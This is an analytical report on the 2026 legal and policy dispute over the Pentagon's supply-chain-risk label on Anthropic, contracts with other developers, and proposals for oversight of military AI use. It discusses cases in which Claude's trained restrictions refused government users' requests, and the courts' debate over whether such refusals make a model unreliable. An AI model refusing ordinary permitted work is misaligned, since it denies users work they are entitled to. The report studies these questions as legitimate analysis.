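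Lin inferred the government's motive from its own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government had also told her that it feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing.

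Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went well beyond the choices a customer makes. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test.

In the view of the D.C. Circuit's majority, this was an ordinary contract disagreement, and the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The history gives this view some support, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while receiving a Top Secret clearance and a large Pentagon agreement, and the trouble began only when it refused the new term. If suppliers could turn a refusal into protected speech by explaining it in public, the government would find it hard to insist on any term.

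The majority was also reviewing a narrower action, only the exclusion under § 4713, while Lin considered the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained insults and sweeping orders. A judge could reasonably find that those posts were retaliatory and that a later, more limited decision had an acceptable motive.

But the Department might have been punishing Anthropic for criticising it. That motive falls between the two that the majority contrasted, since criticising the Department is different from both refusing a contract term and supporting regulation. Michael's memo is direct evidence of it. The majority's account explains well why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but less well why an official assessing a technical risk would count press coverage as part of that risk.

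### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear from people before taking away something they have a right to. Lin held that Anthropic had such a right because the government had damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for federal work. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, but Lin found that Anthropic had no meaningful notice or chance to object before the government acted. She also found that Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. She thought a hearing could have made a difference because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

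Lin relied partly on an 18 August ruling by the D.C. Circuit about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that before listing such a company, the government must show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic, an American company, less protection.

Five weeks after the Hesai ruling, the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected Anthropic's own claim. It held that the Department had promptly told the company of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair opportunity to object. In urgent cases, the 2018 act expressly allows the agency head to act first, provided that the supplier gets notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards. Anthropic received its notice by email on 4 March, the day after the determination, according to Bot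 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The dispute over notice therefore depends largely on whether the matter was urgent. The United States had been at war with Iran for three days when Hegseth signed the determination, so the claim of urgency was not absurd. But the Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it is hard to see why it could not have waited a week for Anthropic's reply.

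The courts also describe the notice itself differently. The majority said Anthropic promptly received the "supporting rationale," while Lin found that the company first saw the basis for its designation in court. Both could be right, because there were two designations with separate notices. But Michael's memo was apparently the main source of the Department's reasons under both statutes.

### Does a supply chain risk require hostile intent?

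In *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, Croxton (2026) considers the label unusual for a company like Anthropic and notes that it more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

Lin held that § 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The statute refers to "an adversary", and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, so Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Lin thought that if this made a company an adversary, the secretary could exclude almost any supplier he found difficult.

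The D.C. Circuit's majority, interpreting broader language, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk under § 4713. Its summary gave three facts, none of which makes Anthropic an enemy: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority added that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

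Both courts could be right about their own statutes, because the wording differs. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which makes it difficult to argue that only enemies can pose a risk under the newer law. Congress also used "manipulate", which is broader than "subvert", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

However, "any person" only establishes who can pose the risk, not whether openly selling a product with limits is a way to "manipulate" it. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different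 threats.

Suppose a company sells the Army translation software and states in the user manual that it will not translate instructions for torture. Under Lin's reading of § 3252, the software is not a supply chain risk, because its supplier is neither hostile nor hiding anything. Under the majority's reading of § 4713, it might be one if the Army had reason to fear that it would also refuse to translate an ordinary interrogation manual. That fear is a sensible reason not to buy the software, but much less clearly a reason to bar every contractor from using it on Army work.

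Henderson's dissent seems to have concerned this definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" it. That would be a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits the word "not".

### Trained refusals and access after deployment

The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin focused on the period after delivery, when Anthropic can neither see nor change the model. The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed to steps Anthropic takes before delivery. It noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains the model to follow a constitution, a document setting out broad principles. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" as an example of such a principle.

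These facts are compatible because they concern different fears. A supplier that cannot reach a deployed model cannot switch it off during a battle, so Lin's point refutes Michael's original argument. But Claude might still refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it. A model that weighs principles against each other is also harder to predict than one that follows a list of banned topics, because an officer cannot look up in advance what it will do.

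Lin answered that worry by pointing to the Department's own testing of each new version, and the government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate. Her reply is strong for tasks the testers can foresee but weaker for a crisis unlike anything they thought of, which is when a refusal would do the most harm.

The majority's reliance on trained refusals has a different weakness. The parties were arguing about two contractual bans that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause on 27 February, Claude would have refused the same prompts the next day. A company that accepts such a clause may be more willing to train refusals out of its next model, so the clause had some bearing on the risk. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's concern would apply to them too.

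The majority mentioned refusals "on more than one occasion". Lin described only one episode, at the CDC, which was not using Claude Gov.

The courts' accounts of the overseas operation are harder to reconcile. The majority, in an account closer to Michael's, described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the operation. Lin gave a more specific account, describing only the executive's ambiguous comment to a supplier, and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection. That assurance should have settled most of the uncertainty about this operation, although a commander might still have wondered about the next one.

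The courts also differed on contractors. The government told Lin that ending its own contracts would not stop other companies from using Claude on military projects. She replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated use by contractors as part of the risk. The government's point is fair, since an agency that distrusts a product has little reason to accept it from an integrator, but the government should have raised it before acting.

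The government's later conduct made its fears look less justified. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### What a supplier may refuse and what the government may do

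Neither court held that a developer must accept "any lawful use", or that the Pentagon must buy from a developer that refuses. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. The courts differ over what the government may do beyond switching suppliers.

Under Lin's ruling, a developer can keep its red lines, question how a customer is using its model and criticise the Pentagon in public. The government may not respond by banning the developer across all agencies, ordering contractors to cut all ties with the developer, or applying a label intended for saboteurs. The government could still use § 3252 against an American company if it had a concrete reason to expect covert interference and had considered milder measures. It would also have to hear from the company first, unless the matter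 was urgent.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer can refuse the term, but the Pentagon can then remove its products from the Department's entire supply chain if it makes the findings that § 4713 requires. A developer can presumably still campaign for regulation, because the majority distinguished that from the reason it accepted for the Pentagon's action. The statute covers only work for the agency, so it does not support Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

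The difference could greatly affect a company's finances. As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from its own Pentagon contract and $900 million from defence contractors, $300 million of it from Pentagon projects.

| Government's response to a refused term | Annual revenue at risk |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon ends its own contract | $100 million |
| The Pentagon excludes the developer under § 4713 | $400 million |
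| Contractors obey an order like Hegseth's | $1 billion |

A developer might accept a loss of $100 million to keep a red line but give way if the loss were $400 million. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore weakens the bargaining position of any developer that sells to defence contractors, although the developer keeps its legal right to refuse. Early legal opinion was less favourable to the government. Lawfare had argued that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability, but that Hegseth's designation went further than the law allowed.

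Anthropic also won only part of its case in California. Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction, but she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on a claim about their authority to cut ties with the company, because they had taken only interim steps. She had no power over the § 4713 exclusion, so Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work.

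### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court rulings, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier rulings and Lin's. The Pentagon declined to comment.

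Trade associations had already objected to the ruling. The computer and communications industry group CCIA called it troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but the apparent tension with the Hesai ruling is another reason for the judges to rehear it. Granting a rehearing would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment while the full court considered the case.

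The government also appealed against Lin's temporary order on 2 April, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the two appeals courts disagree about the same events, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to intervene. Until then, a developer negotiating with the Pentagon has to plan for the less favourable ruling, because it is keeping Anthropic out of Pentagon work.

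## How does publicity change these arrangements?

The two courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for arguing in public or had only reacted to its refusal of a contract term. Publicity also affected other developers. OpenAI rewrote part of its agreement within days of announcing it. Google signed its own agreement despite a protest much like the one that had once made it give up a military contract.

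### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI negotiated its agreement with the Pentagon in a few days and announced it within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees soon signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to first place in the App Store. On Monday 2 March, three days after the agreement, Sam Altman posted an internal memo on X announcing the added wording on domestic surveillance. He later acknowledged that the deal was "rushed" and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

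Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash, not to any formal legal review. OpenAI says that the Department shared OpenAI's commitment on surveillance throughout the talks, and that the two sides then worked together to make it explicit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in calling the change a clarification, and Altman's admission suggests it was more than that.

The Pentagon's wish for a deal is a rival explanation. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran started, it had begun to cut off Anthropic, whose model it was using on classified networks. It needed another supplier and could concede some wording. Emil Michael was still exchanging contract language with Anthropic on 4 March, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to bargain with even a company it had just designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI also says it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI developers,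 and that it had asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic. That aim gave OpenAI a reason to seek terms that other companies could accept.

Both explanations are probably right. OpenAI had no evident reason other than public criticism to reopen an agreement it had just made, and the Pentagon might have refused the change if it had not needed a supplier.

Google's agreement in April offers a rough comparison with OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. Google's deal had also attracted less public scrutiny, which fits the idea that pressure improves terms. But by April the Pentagon had already signed OpenAI and xAI, so it had less need to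 make concessions to Google. Bullock also cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

Public pressure had a limited effect even on OpenAI. The amendment covered surveillance but left the clause on autonomous weapons unchanged, although one of Anthropic's two red lines concerned such weapons. Critics could respond only to the paragraphs OpenAI chose to publish. By contrast, companies could object to the whole of the General Services Administration's standard AI clause because the agency had published a complete draft.

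### Google and its staff

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its drone-footage contract under Project Maven after thousands of employees signed a letter against the contract and several resigned. It is the best-known case of protest ending a company's military AI work. Google also published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

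The employees' bargaining power may have mattered more than the publicity. A company that fears losing engineers it cannot easily replace has reason to listen to them even if no newspaper reports their complaint. The 2026 protest helps separate the two effects, because it also received wide coverage but came from staff who were easier to ignore.

Google had already removed its explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website when it revised its principles in February 2025. This was a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot be the reason. Google had meanwhile won other defence business, and the pledge would probably have made it harder to win more. A pledge of this kind is not a contract. Employees could protest when Google withdrew it, but the Pentagon had no wish to enforce it and nobody else had a clear right to.

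On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents were among them. The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that same day.

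Staff continued to complain afterwards. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, who wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, said staff had mainly been encouraged to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she added in remarks to Bloomberg, quoted by The Next Web. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

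A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers since 2018. She also said that Google had responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them.

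This time, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms. Google could argue that refusing them carried serious legal and business risks, because the Pentagon had shown with Anthropic that it could exclude a company from military work. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government had made a "concerted effort to make an example of Anthropic", presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. Staff could embarrass Google by protesting publicly, but publicity about Anthropic's punishment may have helped the Pentagon more than publicity about the protest helped the employees.

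### How the ban spread

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing about weapons and surveillance, but the ban soon reached agencies with little connection to either. Many acted on 27 February, within hours of President Trump's order, according to records described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California:

- The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies.
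- The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude.
- The Federal Housing Finance Agency, the conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The Treasury announced its own ban on 2 March, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

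The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The agency had previously helped Anthropic build the classifier for detecting dangerous nuclear conversations. The court named no projects when it described the orders, so it is unclear whether work on the classifier stopped. Neither red line would have given the agency a reason to stop that work.

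Private companies reacted too. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". On 5 March, Dario Amodei tried to reassure them in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. By then, Hegseth's much broader post telling military contractors to end all business with Anthropic had been public for six days.

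The simplest explanation for what the agencies did is that they were obeying the president. The reason given in one State Department message was "[p]er POTUS". A confidential order would presumably have had the same effect on the agencies, but publicity may have contributed to the order itself, if Lin was right about the government's motive.

The worried customers are better evidence that publicity spread the damage. Many of them probably had no military contracts, so neither the president's order nor the formal designation bound them. They learned of the dispute because Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media, with insults, before the Department finished the formal paperwork. If the Pentagon had ended Anthropic's contract by private letter, most of them would have had little reason to call.

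### Chilled speech

People may also say less if they see the government punish a critic, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The government did not dispute that its actions against Anthropic would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the actions threatened "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations reported that government contractors feared the government would treat them similarly without any prior "findings or process".

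The government's lawyer did little to calm these fears. When Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September renewed the worry. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former American officials urged the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

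It is harder to show that anyone has stopped speaking. The legal test concerns how an ordinary person would react, so Lin did not have to identify people who had gone silent, and such people leave few records. The employees and associations that filed briefs were evidently still willing to speak. The government pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". Lin replied that her temporary order had protected the company since March, so its behaviour did not show what would have happened without that protection. Her point is fair, but the size of the chilling effect remains unknown. The best evidence would come from developers that objected to a Pentagon contract but kept quiet, and they are unlikely to disclose their objections.

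### Cooperation over Mythos

Even so, Anthropic and the government were soon working together again. After briefing senior officials, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin's temporary order. The project gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. It started with about 40 organisations and later expanded to roughly 150 in more than 15 countries.

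Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by 16 April the White House was discussing how agencies could use the model. An administration official told Axios that the talks were making progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. The next day Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Both sides called the meeting productive. Less than seven weeks earlier, Bessent had announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

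Even the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model, and one source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Department was using it more widely.

Civilian agencies probably dealt with Anthropic more out of need than restored trust. Agencies such as the Energy Department wanted to protect the power grid and the financial system from hackers, and Anthropic's red lines did not prevent that use. Lin's order also mattered because it suspended the president's ban, leaving them free to deal with the company. Without the order, the ban would presumably have covered Mythos too.

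Anthropic's public statements about its red lines had contributed to its break with the government, but its public warnings that Mythos could supercharge hacking may have helped by giving officials a reason to talk to it again. A second official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to find "friendly ears in the government", and added, "They're succeeding."

CISA, the civilian cyberdefence agency, received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, but the White House had not set clear rules for using it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same complaint from technology leaders at other agencies.

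On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. As a result, parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

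The government relented within weeks, first by letting more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). By 1 July the Commerce Department was preparing to lift the controls on both models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The government had cited national security, not the contract dispute, as its reason for the controls, so the episode is weak evidence that publicity was still damaging the relationship.

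By September the administration was openly divided. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

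Trump attacked Anthropic in public as fiercely as Hegseth did, yet the company's relations with the White House recovered and those with the Pentagon did not. This is some evidence that publicity did not cause the whole rupture. The Pentagon wanted the "all lawful uses" clause more than any other part of the government did. The disagreement over terms therefore seems to have done more lasting damage than the publicity, which made the damage spread further and faster.

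### Private talks and public terms

Amodei and Michael stayed courteous and narrowed their differences in their emails, which are the best argument for negotiating in private. In private, negotiators can suggest a concession and withdraw it without embarrassment. It is harder to compromise after telling the public that a decision "is final", as Hegseth did, or that one "cannot in good conscience" agree, as Amodei did.

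Secrecy also protects classified work, and partial disclosures about it can mislead the public. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark caused alarmed speculation online. Defense One reported that a US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the agency had been using Mythos in an authorised test of its own networks, but outsiders could not check either account.

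Private talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not produced an agreement by Hegseth's deadline. They were also never entirely private, since news reports in January and February described both sides' positions, citing people familiar with the matter. Private talks also leave out people with a stake in the result, including the Americans whose data a model might search and most of the engineers who built it. OpenAI's text, negotiated privately in a few days, lasted only a weekend once outsiders could read it.

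The case for disclosure is that outsiders can find gaps the negotiators missed or preferred to leave. How much outsiders learn depends on what becomes public and who decides that.

| What becomes public | What outsiders can learn | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Only that an agreement exists | Which company supplies the military | Whether the agreement sets any limits |
| Extracts chosen by the company, as with OpenAI | The wording of the main limits | The type of contract, and whether other clauses weaken the limits |
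| A leak, as with Google | Terms the company did not announce | Whether the reported wording is exact and complete |
| Court records, as with Anthropic | Emails, technical facts and the government's stated reasons | Details that remain classified or sealed |

Court records have been the most informative source by far. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed that the company cannot access a deployed model and that Michael thought a deal was "very close". But lawsuits are a poor method of disclosure because they usually come after the relationship has broken down.

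The parties could keep their drafts private and publish the limits once they have signed. That would preserve most of the benefits of quiet negotiation and let outsiders examine the result. Publishing a ban on monitoring Americans would give a foreign enemy little useful information, unlike publishing details of how a safeguard works or what a unit is using the model for. Outsiders would see the terms too late to shape the first version, but OpenAI and the Pentagon have shown that they can amend an agreement in three days when both want to.

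## Who else could check how the systems are used?

Outsiders can read a published agreement to learn what the Pentagon may do with a model, but checking what it actually does requires giving access to the work to somebody who did not negotiate the contract. That could be a review body inside the developer, an outside assessor, an inspector general or a congressional committee. Judges can also check, but only after somebody sues, and they may defer to the Pentagon on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in the September ruling covered by Reuters.

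### A review body inside the company

The most detailed plan for a company to check its own government contracts comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google's agreement with the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the 25-page framework he wrote for Google in March. He has since published a version that any AI company could adopt, with one standard on targeting and one on profiling.

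The targeting standard bars the company's models from any system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. That person must be identifiable and form an independent judgement. A system that proposes targets too fast for anyone to examine them fails the standard, even if an officer approves every one. The standard also applies when the model is one component of a larger targeting system, but it exempts defences against incoming weapons.

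The profiling standard bars the company's models from turning bulk data, including records bought from brokers, into profiles of people who are not already individual subjects of an investigation. It also requires a judge's order to analyze data about any individual on American soil, or any citizen or permanent resident abroad.

In the earlier example of an analyst who buys phone location data, this standard would forbid tracing the owners of every phone that passes a naval base. It would probably also forbid listing the phones that repeatedly appear near a foreign spy's phone, which Anthropic's policy probably allows. It would allow counting the phones in a port each hour, because the count identifies nobody. OpenAI's ban protects Americans, but location records do not show nationality. Turner's standard avoids this problem by protecting everyone in the country, including tourists.

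A seven-member body would review contracts against both standards. At least four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that work with government customers, and one from outside AI, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. The company's chief scientist would appoint them, and two or three members would hold Top Secret clearances. Contracts for translation, logistics and similar work would go ahead without waiting for the body. Before the company signs a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, the body would review it.

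If a customer insists on "all lawful use", the company asks to see the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. A neutral auditor, whom both sides must accept, then checks compliance. The Pentagon could stall by rejecting every candidate, so the parties would do better to name the auditor in the contract.

### One targeting contract

Suppose an integrator wants to use a company's model to propose and rank targets for a military command. The command expects 1,000 proposals a day and will have ten reviewers on duty at all times, so each reviewer will have about 14 minutes per target. The example is invented, but the steps and time limits come from Turner's framework.

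| Step | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Review before signing | 10 business days, plus up to 10 more | Cleared members study the classified plans and brief the others. The body finds that 14 minutes is too short for an independent judgement. |
| Report to the chief scientist | 2 business days | The body sends its finding and reasons. |
| Chief scientist's decision | 2 business days | The chief scientist passes the case to the chief executive. |
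| Chief executive's decision | Up to 30 days for written reasons | The chief executive explains why the company will go ahead, then signs. |
| Referral to the board | 10 business days | Five members stand by the finding, so it goes to a committee of the company's board, which need not act. |
| Report to staff | Once a year | AI staff learn that the chief executive overrode one finding and that the body still disagreed. |

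The case reaches the chief executive at most 24 business days, or nearly five weeks, after the body confirms that it has all the documents. The body decides which documents it needs, so the whole process could take longer, and a sales team would probably complain about that.

The voting rules make it harder to send a profiling case to the board than a targeting case. Five of the seven members can send a targeting case, so the four researchers and the outside member could do it without the others. A profiling case needs six, so at least one member from the government-facing teams would have to agree.

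The contract would also fail if the command wanted the model on a network with no outside connection, because the framework allows targeting work only where the company can monitor the model and suspend it within 72 hours. Many classified networks are isolated by design, so this rule alone would exclude much of the work the Pentagon wants from AI companies.

### What can a body achieve if it cannot block contracts?

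Nobody may remove the monitoring and suspension tools without the body's approval, but the chief scientist or chief executive can overrule it on everything else. Turner intended the framework to make unethical deals more difficult, not to prevent them.

The yearly report would probably be a weak deterrent because it counts overrides without naming the contracts or explaining the objections. Google signed its agreement on the day more than 600 employees publicly asked it not to, so an internal report of one override might not have concerned its leaders much.

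A less prominent rule, which could matter more, lets any employee assigned to a government project ask whether it complies. If they learn that leadership overrode a finding, the company cannot require them to keep working on the project. In the example, the chief executive would have to consider whether enough engineers would stay. This gives staff some bargaining power over a particular contract, which petitions about company policy have not given them.

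The review would also create a record. Turner argues that this would protect the company, citing a 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Under Turner's plan, a company lawyer would attend the body's discussions so that the company could keep them confidential and disclose them only when that helped its defence. This may work less well than Turner hopes, because a lawyer's presence does not automatically make a discussion privileged, and courts often require a party that relies on part of a privileged record to disclose the rest. To the extent that it worked, it would also keep the findings from victims and the public.

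Google's conduct suggests that internal review can stop a project with an obvious purpose. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, show that an ethics review preceded the decision, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. A reviewer can recognise a drone swarm as a weapons project, but an agreement covering "any lawful government purpose" specifies no particular use to examine. That is why the framework's requirement for the legal memoranda is so important, though the Pentagon would be very reluctant to meet it.

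### Objections to the framework

According to Turner, Google never evaluated the framework. He sent it on 1 April to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They had not assessed it when Google signed its agreement later that month. Turner acknowledges that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations.

He also accepts the most practical objection, that the Pentagon would have refused these terms and bought from xAI. He replies that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. The coalition is the better argument, because a company that walks away alone keeps its own models out of the work but does little to change how the military uses other companies' models.

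Hassabis had already questioned this kind of structure in an interview for a book about DeepMind. He doubted that a board would make the right decision under real pressure, and thought that people who set firm limits years in advance would probably put them in the wrong places. He preferred to earn the trust of Google's leaders and influence decisions from within. Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, has more money and friendships to lose, and doesn't have to report what happened. Google's agreement supports Turner, since Hassabis's position inside the company produced no binding limit that outsiders can see.

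Most comments on Turner's essay were about Google and the government, not the framework's details, but some of the points also apply to the framework. One reader argued that state agencies have always found ways around restrictions when they badly wanted to. Another suggested that companies should agree in public and then quietly fail to deliver. Turner replied that under its agreement, Google has no veto and must adjust its safeguards on request, which leaves little room for that. A third reader credited Anthropic's legal structure for the company's refusal to give way, but others doubted that any such structure would hold if the people in charge wanted to get around it.

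The framework depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the body and can overrule it. Turner wrote it with Jeff Dean in mind. Dean was Google's chief scientist and had publicly supported Anthropic in court, but he did not take up the idea and left the company a few months later. Under the framework, the body's chair would then have taken over his powers. But the chief executive could still have dissolved the body after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing its unresolved findings.

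### Independent assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

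OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, but it cannot impose a delay.

These assessors are more independent than a review body whose members work for the company. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because examiners are public officials with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

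The assessors also examine the developer, not its customers. Anthropic's staff cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, so employee-like access would not let METR see it either. An assessor at OpenAI might learn more, because OpenAI runs the classifiers around its model, but would need the right clearance.

Several things would have to change before assessors could examine classified use:

- The Pentagon would have to consent, since it controls the networks and decides who needs to see the work.
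- Assessors would need security clearances and a secure place to read prompts and results.
- The system would have to keep those records. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require companies to retain no data.
- Somebody outside the office under review would have to decide what to redact, or that office could use secrecy to hide its mistakes.
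- Findings too sensitive to publish would have to go to someone who could act on them, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

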